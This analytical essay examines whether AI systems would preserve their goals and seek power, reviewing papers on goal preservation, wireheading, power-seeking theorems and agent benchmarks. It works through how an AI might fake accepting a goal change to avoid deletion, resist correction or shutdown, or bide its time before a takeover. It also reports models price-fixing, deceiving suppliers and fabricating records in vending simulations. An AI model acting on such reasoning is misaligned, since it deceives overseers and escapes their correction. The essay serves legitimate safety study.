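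| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 million | 50 million | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 10 million | 10 million | Either |
| Realistic | 10 million | 0 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each row. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that always returns 1, because no step can score more than 1. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself, so it may wreck its own goal by accident. The realistic agent makes only changes that leave its behaviour just as good by its original goal, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

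One example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can permanently set its own utility to 1 by typing a particular command instead of a move. The hedonistic program types the command, but the realistic one keeps playing because it predicts that its later self would otherwise stop trying to win at chess.

Bill Hibbard had already proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition, so in their model every optimal realistic agent avoids harmful changes to itself, even if it breaks ties at random. The definition of a realistic agent already includes Bostrom's first premise, so it is "nearly tautological", as they concede, that such an agent does well by its original goal. The comparison between the three agents is more useful. All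 three maximise something, but only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal, and knowing that an AI is a capable maximiser is not enough to tell which of the three it is.

A realistic agent protects a bad goal just as well as a good one, so if the designers made a mistake in u₁, the agent resists correction. If they wanted it to start with a rough goal and learn a better one from people, it would prefer to turn the learning off, because the better goal is a corruption when judged by the rough one.

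### When giving way makes more paperclips

According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a rational paperclip maximiser will want "by default" to prevent tampering with its final goals. A big enough threat can override this default. Suppose the AI would make a billion paperclips if left alone, but its engineers have noticed what it wants. They offer it a new goal that would lead it to spend half its resources on paperclips and half on bridges. If it resists, they have a 60 per cent chance of deleting it.

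- Resist: 0.4 × 1 billion = 0.4 billion paperclips
- Accept: 0.5 × 1 billion = 0.5 billion paperclips

The AI therefore accepts the offer, judging it entirely by its present goal, as Bostrom's first premise requires. His second premise is false here because changing the goal makes paperclips more plentiful. If the chance of deletion were 30 per cent, resisting would be worth 0.7 billion and the AI would refuse. The break-even chance of deletion is 50 per cent.

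For the AI to split its resources like this, the new goal must have diminishing returns in both paperclips and bridges.

The AI could also pretend to accept the change. If the engineers had a 20 per cent chance of catching and deleting it, pretending would yield an expected 0.8 billion paperclips, more than an honest change would. Pretending becomes the worse option once the engineers can catch more than half of such attempts. The exception therefore depends on how well other people can tell what the AI's goal is. If they can tell well and the AI does change, it would still want both paperclips and bridges years later, when nobody could delete it, and would have the usual reason to keep wanting both.

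Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions of this sort. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an AI might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and then show the function to a rival. Retaliating would leave the AI worse off, but a rival who could see that the AI really wanted to retaliate might never attack. Bostrom similarly suggests that an AI could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal to get deals that nobody would otherwise offer it. Miller and colleagues start from Shulman's case in their argument about bargaining AIs, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020).

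The remaining exceptions involve unusual utility functions. A utility function might refer to itself. Omohundro imagines one that measures the total time for which the AI's stored utility function is set to zero, so the AI does best by overwriting that function. Or part of the function might take up so much storage, and matter so rarely, that the AI gains by deleting that part. The maximiser's goal doesn't refer to itself and takes little storage, so neither exception gives it much reason to change its goal. Threats and deals might, as long as someone is able to make them.

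### The timing problem

Those exceptions are all based on the assumption that a rational agent needs a reason to give up its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject that assumption in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They separate means-rationality, which is choosing suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. The case for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that means-rationality never requires an agent to keep a goal.

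Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will wake up on the second without the goal. She knows this, but paints all day without pressing the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she leaves it half-painted. According to Southan and colleagues, there is no moment at which Marian has a goal and fails to take a means that it requires, even though her original goal is never achieved.

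The obvious objection is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses the button, but she doesn't press it. A critic raised this objection on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan's post about the paper. The critic argued that irrationality about means consists in not taking the necessary means, and that a person can do that well before the failure occurs. Southan and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational to deprive yourself now of something you will need later, but they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has that goal by the time of the failure.

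Other critics thought the argument described an extremely short-sighted agent. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips today, but one also makes the AI want cakes from tomorrow. An AI that counts only today's paperclips is indifferent between them, but one that counts paperclips over its whole lifespan prefers the action that leaves its goal unchanged. Planning even two steps ahead is usually enough to produce that preference. Southan replied that short-sightedness was irrelevant and that the real disagreement was about what it means to have a goal.

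He seems to be right about where the disagreement lies, so the timing problem does little against the maximiser. Some goals lapse harmlessly. If a woman is learning the piano because she feels like it, she has no duty to guard against losing interest, and if she loses it, nothing has gone wrong by her own standards. But Yudkowsky's maximiser scores the universe the same way whether or not anyone still wants paperclips at the time. If an AI with that utility function gave up its goal, it would be choosing fewer paperclips while wanting more, as Marian's critic said.

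Southan's claim is narrow. He denies that rationality alone is enough to make any agent whatever keep its goal. He accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it and that there may be other reasons to expect AIs to preserve theirs, and he does not predict that an AI would drop its goal. Everitt and colleagues lend his claim some unexpected support. Their realistic agent keeps its goal because of how it evaluates the future, and somebody has to build or train an AI to evaluate the future that way.

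### Altering the measure of success

The story might also fail because the AI cheats instead of making paperclips. Omohundro describes rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains that refused food and sex and pressed a button for stimulation all day. The same behaviour in an AI is called "wireheading". His chess robot has an internal register that records how many games it has won. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess.

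The same could happen to an AI whose goal is a high reading on the factory's paperclip counter. A 64-bit counter goes up to about 18 quintillion, and the AI could reach that reading by typing in the number, without using the large amount of steel needed to make that many paperclips.

Omohundro replies that this is a fault in how the goal was formulated. An AI that wants chess victories in the world gains nothing from a false record of them. A paperclip maximiser would likewise have a reason to prevent the cheating, since a corrupted counter would lead it to make bad decisions about paperclips. In the abstract of his 2008 paper, Omohundro therefore predicts that almost all systems will guard their "utility measurement systems" as well as their utility functions.

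Tampering with the counter is a separate problem from rewriting goals, although the two look alike. The hedonistic chess program changes its goal, whereas an AI that tampers with the counter keeps its original goal of a high reading and achieves it by an unintended route. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem covers only changes to the goal. Their realistic agent would refuse to alter its utility function, but might still wirehead by tampering with the chessboard software so that it reported wins.

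An AI that set its own paperclip counter to the maximum would make very few paperclips, but it might still be dangerous. It could then improve only the chance that the counter stays there, and engineers who want their factory back would threaten that. Everitt and colleagues warn that a hedonistic agent that has perfected its own score might care only about surviving to enjoy it, and could be hard to stop. They also think it might not care whether anyone shut it down. The outcome depends on details that their model leaves out, chiefly whether the AI's goal covers future readings or only the present one.

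### What counts as a paperclip

Omohundro's remedy, a goal about the world itself, requires the AI to have a model of the world that includes paperclips. The difficulty is that a learning AI will replace its model with better ones. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc asked what happens to the goal when the model changes. An agent's "ontology" is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains.

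His example is an AI that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. Then the AI learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The old utility function assigns numbers to states that the AI no longer believes in. The AI can't make plans until it finds a way to translate that function into its new model.

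De Blanc suggests a method for simple cases. The AI matches each state in its new model to the states in the old one that most resemble it, then gives the new state the average of their scores, weighted by how well they match. Two states resemble each other if they look the same to the AI and the same actions lead from them to similar results.

De Blanc tried this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the squares between look alike. It then discovers that there are five squares. A program searched for the best map, starting from random guesses. The best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the centre square of the five almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The table gives the resulting scores for de Blanc's goal and for an AI that had wanted to stand on the third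 square from the left.

| New square | Old square it matches | Score if the goal was the right-hand end | Score if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

When the AI's goal is to reach the right-hand end, the method gives the answer anyone would expect. The result is less comfortable when the goal is the third square from the left, which the method maps to the fourth. That makes sense if the goal was to be next to the right-hand end, but not if it was to be two steps from the left. The original goal doesn't settle which was meant, because in a corridor of four squares both descriptions fit the same square.

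A paperclip has many more features than a square in a corridor. It is a piece of bent wire about three centimetres long that holds sheets of paper, and somebody made it for that purpose. Paperclips from an ordinary factory have all these features, but an AI that can build things atom by atom could make objects with only some of them. If size doesn't matter, it can make each paperclip a thousandth as long, wide and thick, and get a billion of them from the metal that used to make one. If holding paper matters, those don't count, and the AI would need to keep some paper. It might also have to decide whether paperclips in a computer simulation count.

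The argument for goal preservation doesn't determine which translation of its goal the AI should choose. The AI can't pick the one that would produce the most paperclips, because the translation determines what counts as a paperclip. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might change how it represents its goal in order to carry the goal over into a new ontology, but this assumes there is a correct way to carry it over. De Blanc calls his own translation method ad hoc, and it works only for small models with a finite number of states.

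The maximiser might end up making something that its builders would not recognise as a paperclip. This weakens the prediction that the universe would fill with paperclips, but it does little to reduce the danger to people, because most ways of settling the definition leave a goal that has no place for them. A few definitions are exceptions. For example, if a paperclip is something that a person could use to hold papers together, the AI might need it to be at least possible for a person to exist.

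De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by giving the AI a goal about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. He rejects this because a reward signal is only a stand-in for what the builders care about, and the AI may seek to manipulate it, which is wireheading again. Builders who want a definition of success that the AI can't fake are therefore pushed back towards concepts that may shift as it learns.

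### Keeping the goal through redesign

An AI that tries to keep its goal can still lose it. Everitt and colleagues assume that their agent knows exactly what each change to itself will do, and they call relaxing that assumption an important next step. *Model-based Utility Functions* quotes a stricter safeguard from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose "Gödel machine" is a design for a program that rewrites any part of itself, including its utility function, only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. This suits a program whose goal is written in its code, but an AI whose goal is spread across billions of numbers in a neural network would first have to work out what to prove.

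If the AI can't be certain that a redesign would preserve its goal, it has to weigh the risk of losing the goal against the benefit of the redesign. A maximiser is as reckless about this as it is about double-or-nothing bets. Suppose that a redesign would double the AI's lifetime output from one billion paperclips to two billion, with a 5 per cent chance of corrupting its goal so badly that it made none. The expected number is 0.95 × 2 billion, or 1.9 billion, so it goes ahead. After twenty redesigns on the same terms, it would be about a million times as productive, but the chance that it still had its goal would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, even though it had valued the goal correctly at every step.

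An AI that expects to run for a billion years can reduce this risk by spending a thousand years checking each redesign, which is a negligible delay on that timescale. If the checks cut the risk to 0.1 per cent each time, its chance of keeping the goal through all twenty redesigns rises to 98 per cent. Drift is therefore most likely when the AI is in a hurry, because a rival is catching up or because its engineers may soon switch it off. An AI that builds a separate successor faces much the same risk as one that redesigns itself, and an AI that runs as many copies has to keep every one of them from drifting.

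Omohundro expects the AI to take great care to keep its goal, since a subtle change could lead it to behave very badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. It probably would be careful, but a strong motive doesn't guarantee success, since even people who badly want to stay sober sometimes start drinking again. How well the AI would succeed is an engineering question about systems that nobody has built.

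### Whether training gives an AI a stable goal

The discussion so far has been about what happens to a goal the AI already has. Bostrom could stipulate that goal in a thought experiment, but developers today have to rely on training, and the result may not be much like a utility function.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an AI won't be a single optimiser whose one overriding goal determines all its others, which is how scenarios of instrumental convergence tend to picture it. The texts that AI systems learn from contain a great many values, which nobody could reduce to one utility function that gives every outcome a precise score. On this view, having many values helps keep an intelligent agent adaptable in an unpredictable world, and a superintelligence would not treat it as a flaw to remove. Omohundro predicted the opposite, that an AI would turn its values into an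 explicit utility function as soon as it could.

The paper's point about texts is a good one, but a system need not end up with the same mixture of values as the texts it was trained on, especially after a second round of training that rewards particular results. The mixture might also shift with the wording of a request or during a long task, which researchers can test in language models. An AI whose values shift like this has no settled goal by which to judge a proposed change, so Bostrom's first premise doesn't clearly apply to it.

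In the discussion of Southan's post, a critic argued that the goals to worry about are those an agent holds the way Gandhi cared about not committing murder. Gandhi had many values and no known utility function, but he would still have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he could foresee the killings and opposed them. For the same reason, an AI with a hundred loosely balanced values could resist correction of one that was strongly held and mistaken, even if the AI was nothing like a paperclip maximiser.

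## Whether almost any goal leads to seeking unlimited power

An AI that holds on to its goal endangers people only if the goal gives it a reason to take what they have. Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that nearly any goal would, because an agent can usually pursue its goal more effectively if it survives and has more resources. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the general form of this argument.

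### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's wording of the thesis contains an inference that is easy to miss. He writes that attaining certain things would help with a wide range of goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two halves of that sentence and adds a third claim, which an argument for catastrophe also needs:

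1. Goal Realisation: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

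Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue money to about the same extent. Few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad attributes this partly to their poor chances of success and partly to most people finding world domination unappealing.

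Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on what the pursuit requires, how likely it is to succeed and what else the agent could be doing. This would apply even to someone with no scruples. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, inventing new technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk.

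So an agent can find power useful and still not pursue it, or pursue it and stop well before causing a catastrophe. Several researchers have tried to close these gaps in the argument with mathematics.

### Counting goals on a small tree

Suppose an AI in a factory can either press its own off switch, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and then choose between making paperclips, making staples and building bridges. We know nothing about what it wants, so we treat every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely. There are 24 rankings, and each outcome comes top in six of them. Staying on therefore leads to the favourite outcome in 18 rankings, or three quarters of them. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the figure would be 99 per cent.

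Although none of these rankings includes a fear of death or a love of power, the AI usually stays on, because staying on allows more of the possible outcomes, usually including the one it ranks highest.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version of this. They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal agent chooses its moves so as to collect the largest total reward, with a discount factor γ shrinking the later rewards. They define the power of a state s as

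power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the largest total the agent can collect starting from s, and the average is over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which it can't affect. The fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. In the factory, let each outcome's reward be a random number between 0 and 100. An AI that is off has a power of 50, the average of one such number. An AI that is on can take the best of three, which averages 75.

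The theorem compares two branches where the larger contains a copy of the smaller, meaning that if we relabelled the states, the agent could do everything on the larger branch that it could do on the smaller one. It also assumes that the agent can't reach either branch by another route. If we shuffle any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. Being switched off is a state that the agent can never leave, so almost any other branch contains a copy of it.

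This is a good answer to the complaint that people who expect an AI to resist shutdown are projecting human instincts onto a machine. But the result depends on the agent being patient. With a discount factor of 0, the factory AI would care only about its next state, so it would be as likely to press the switch as not. The result also depends on the agent choosing perfectly, but Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends it to many imperfect ways of choosing, provided that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. The more powerful move is not always more likely to be the best one, and the dissertation includes a case where seeking power is a detour and that move is best only a third of the time.

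The gap between staying on and taking over is larger. The factory AI that stays on makes paperclips, staples or bridges, and none of the outcomes in the tree harms anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In his dissertation, Turner goes further and predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He may be right, but the world is much more complicated than any environment in which he has counted the outcomes.

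### Dreamland

Thorstad suggests replacing the off switch with a place he calls Dreamland. An AI that enters can never leave, but inside it can move freely between many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If the factory's Dreamland offers nine kinds of counting, nine of the 12 outcomes are now in Dreamland. For three quarters of the rankings, the AI's best choice is therefore to go in permanently.

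If the theorem is a good guide to what AIs will do, engineers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. The natural reply is that an intelligent AI would see nine kinds of counting as much the same thing, and no better than being off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting outcomes. An AI might also see paperclips, staples and bridges as much the same thing.

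Thorstad then asks why the shuffled versions of a goal should matter. Suppose he meets an old lady at a crossing, and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling those numbers produces someone who would rather rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, there are four outcomes again, and a crime comes first in three quarters of the possible rankings. But Thorstad's upbringing and capacity to learn made some values far more likely than others, and the number of available crimes had little effect on which values he acquired. He therefore does not conclude that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding.

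I expect the same of a trained AI, up to a point. Developers do not choose rewards at random, so three quarters is not an estimate of what share of AIs will avoid shutdown. But training can favour bad goals, and anyone who expects it to needs an argument about training. The theorem then explains why many of the resulting mistakes would involve avoiding shutdown.

### When an agent leaves a region alone

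*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) examines what an agent would do to a part of the world whose condition makes no difference to it, rather than counting how many goals lead to seeking power. The model divides the universe into regions. The agent scores the final state of each region, and its utility is the sum of those scores. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent follows the feasible plan that gives the highest utility.

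Much depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a course of action that returns all the resources it used in a region and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return more energy than it took to build them. Suppose an AI can score at most 100 without resources from the region where people live, and a cheap lunch there would raise this to 108. If the AI is indifferent to the region, every optimal plan takes resources from it. This is still true if the state of the region can change the AI's score by up to 5 points, since 108 is more than 105. If it can change the score by 8 points or more, the theorem no longer applies, and the AI may leave the region alone.

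An agent in this model therefore spares a region only if its utility depends on that region or if taking the resources yields no net gain. Likewise, it prefers trade to seizure as long as trade yields more.

An agent that cares about a region may not protect the people in it. In a toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110 and like it that way. An agent that is indifferent to their region burns all four bits to make 1s elsewhere. An agent that values 1s in their region, and has energy to spare, changes it to 1111, which also destroys the pattern the people wanted.

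Some critics argue that space contains so many resources that a powerful AI would not bother with the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere is no reason to leave the Earth's valuable resources unused. A square metre of land receives roughly three kilowatt-hours of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold about ten times that much energy. An AI that could collect this energy for a net gain would do so in addition to mining the asteroids. This reply holds if the AI can do both, but an AI that started with few machines would have to choose where to send them.

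The model makes it very easy to take resources, because the agent knows what every action will do and other agents appear only as features of a region whose behaviour it can predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems would have to rely on approximations. The general theorem shows only that the agent takes something from the region, possibly a small amount. In the toy example, the agent strips the region almost completely because burning a bit uses no resources and no one resists.

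Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that a result like this depends mainly on how the agent weighs people against everything else, and little on instrumental convergence. That seems correct. An AI that gives people's lives no weight will sacrifice them for any net gain, but someone still has to explain why the AI would give them no weight.

### Random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. He gives each way the world could go a random number for how much she likes it. The numbers are all drawn with the same average, and each is drawn independently, so learning how much she likes one world gives no information about how much she likes any other.

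Suppose Sia makes a single choice between two acts with different consequences. Gallow proves that she is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing the Macarena. If she has n acts to choose from and cares which one she performs, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act. With four acts, this is 12.5 per cent.

Besides Sia's bias towards preserving her desires, he finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow her more choices later. The second of these biases works in the same way as the factory tree. Suppose she can see five prizes, one for each of the next five days, and can take only one. On the first day she compares that day's prize with the best of the other four, so all else being equal she has a one in five chance of taking it.

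But an agent that tends to keep later choices available does not necessarily protect itself. Gallow imagines offering Sia, an agent with random desires, either a safe option that ends the game or a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. She is more likely to play at first because playing leads to more possible choices. Getting rid of people might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents often force decisions on us.

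These biases make some acts more likely than others without making them likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

This is a strong objection to anyone who argues from ignorance alone. It is less informative about agents with recognisable goals, because Sia's desires are so disorderly. Even if we know that she loves a world with a million paperclips, we can't infer whether she would like a million and one. An agent that wants more of something values similar worlds similarly, and extra energy or steel will help it much more reliably than it helps Sia.

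### Powers that nobody can rank

Christian Tarsney also begins with an unknown goal in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but he doesn't assume that an agent's liking for one outcome is independent of its liking for another. He measures power by the range of probabilities over outcomes that an agent can bring about. Suppose one situation allows everything that another does, and a little more in every direction. Any expected-utility maximiser that is not indifferent between all outcomes prefers the first situation, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival usually comes close to having this advantage over death, because a living agent can generally get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

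Most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two powers. A veto removes one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the expected utility of each power for two agents.

| Agent | Veto | Boost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
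| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 | Veto |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | Boost |

Without knowing something about an agent's goals, we can't always tell which of two situations gives it more power, in a sense that predicts its behaviour. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict which ones agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose.

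Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty could not be in a better position, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent already has excellent prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict much more about an AI with a good chance of controlling nearly everything than about one in a world like the present, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power is risky.

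One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as they would if an AI wanted people's atoms for paperclips and the people wanted to keep their atoms.

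### A stipulated goal and a trained one

The thought experiment specifies the maximiser's goal, so it doesn't depend on what most goals would favour. Objections to shuffled rewards and random desires therefore don't apply. The maximiser would stay out of Dreamland because it could make no paperclips there. In Tarsney's terms it is extremely hard to please, because almost every future is close to worthless compared with a universe full of paperclips. Thorstad's reasons for not robbing a bank wouldn't restrain it, since it has no values besides making paperclips.

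Gallow's point about what an agent sacrifices for power applies to the maximiser, but the only sacrifice that matters to it is paperclips. Suppose it would make 10 billion paperclips by working obediently in its factory and 10²⁰ by controlling the planet. If a failed takeover would leave it with none, the attempt is worth making whenever the chance of success exceeds one in 10 billion, whereas a person facing such odds would almost certainly stay in the factory.

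The maximiser would compare attempting a takeover now with attempting one later. If its chance of success is one in a million today and will be one in ten after a decade of good behaviour, it should behave well for a decade. It may never attack if people keep its chances low enough, or if working with them continues to bring it more paperclips than it could expect from attacking. Its goal gives it a reason to want unlimited power, but whether it should try to seize that power depends on how people could respond and what it gains by working with them.

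A real AI's goal is also uncertain, and Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that it may have several final goals. Avoiding shutdown might help with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. An existential catastrophe would make many goals impossible to achieve. We would need to know the AI's goals and how much weight it gave each before concluding that it would resist shutdown even when its actions were leading to catastrophe.

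A small error in an AI's goals would not be enough to make it accept the disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an AI which slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning that it had a goal people would not want it to have. To accept humanity's disempowerment, an AI would need to care far too little about it, or to value something else so much that an achievable amount could outweigh it. The examples of mislearned goals he reviews are much milder. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

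Like Salib and Goldstein, Thorstad expects training on human writing to make such mistakes less likely. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but a hypothetical answer is weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

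An AI could also have decent values alongside one unlimited goal that outweighs them once the AI is powerful enough. Suppose it gives human welfare up to 100 points, and gives paperclips one point per trillion, with no upper limit. While it can make only a billion paperclips, they are worth a thousandth of a point, and it treats people well. If it gains the means to make 10²⁰, they are worth 100 million points, far more than human welfare can be.

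## What experiments show about single-minded AI systems

Nobody has built the AI in the thought experiment, so researchers test language models, whose goals come partly from training and partly from instructions in a prompt. In many tests the model works as an agent, meaning that a program lets it take actions, such as sending emails or buying stocks, step by step until the task ends. The results are evidence about whether such systems adopt instrumental goals, keep to a goal through long tasks, and stop when they have enough.

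### Instrumental goals on paper and in business

Yufei He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, introduced a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, called InstrumentalEval. Its 76 tasks fall into six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deceiving people. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The model must say how it would handle them, including any steps that people might not notice. A second AI model scores the response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and a score of 0.5 or higher counts as instrumental.

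A high score means that the model wrote something devious, but it doesn't establish that the model has a lasting goal. The model has no real conference to protect, and some of the prompts come close to asking for a devious answer.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to follow one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its developers had published saved copies, or checkpoints, from different stages. The model learned first from example answers, then from people's or models' preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics and coding, whose answers a program can check. If rewarding success makes a model more inclined to seek power, the rate of instrumental responses should rise in that last stage. Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 checkpoints, five of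 which appear here.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The exact peak means little, because each task is worth 1.3 percentage points and the checkpoints on either side of step 200 scored 34 and 38 per cent. There is stronger evidence for the later fall. Between the first checkpoint and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and three started. The score of a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, over the same stretch of training.

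However, these scores came from GPT-4o, and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with its verdicts 69 per cent of the time on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate. A judge that answered "no" to every response would have agreed with GPT-4o 68 per cent of the time, because GPT-4o itself usually answered "no". At the final checkpoint, Gemini agreed with GPT-4o 88 per cent of the time, exactly as often as such a judge would have. Gemini therefore seems to have found very little instrumental behaviour at any stage, and the rise and fall depend on GPT-4o's verdicts.

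If the fall is real, it may have more to do with what the training rewarded than with reinforcement learning in general. A program that checks proofs gives a model little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone, but other rewards do. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained models in four games with loopholes in the rules, and the models often learned to exploit them without instruction. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own winnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model learned to betray its partner and also became more selfish in unrelated tests, such as dividing money with a stranger.

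Stronger models have had more chance to act on an instrumental goal rather than just write about one. The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. This goal is similar to making as many paperclips as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

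How ruthlessly the models behaved varied from one release to the next:

- In May 2026 Andon Labs, in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors. The company found none of their deception or power-seeking. The model also earned less.
- Both habits came back with Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. In other simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.
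- Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors and paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, as reported in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It reasoned in one run that ignoring refund requests had no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won.
- In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes all three deceiving suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Opus 5.5 made up price histories.

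Fable 5's plan is a clear case of an instrumental goal. Nobody told it to control a rival's supplies, but it planned to do so because that would bring in money. This supports what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents are likely to pursue power when it helps them. It doesn't show catastrophic pursuit, because the plan would only have given Fable 5 control over a rival's snack deliveries.

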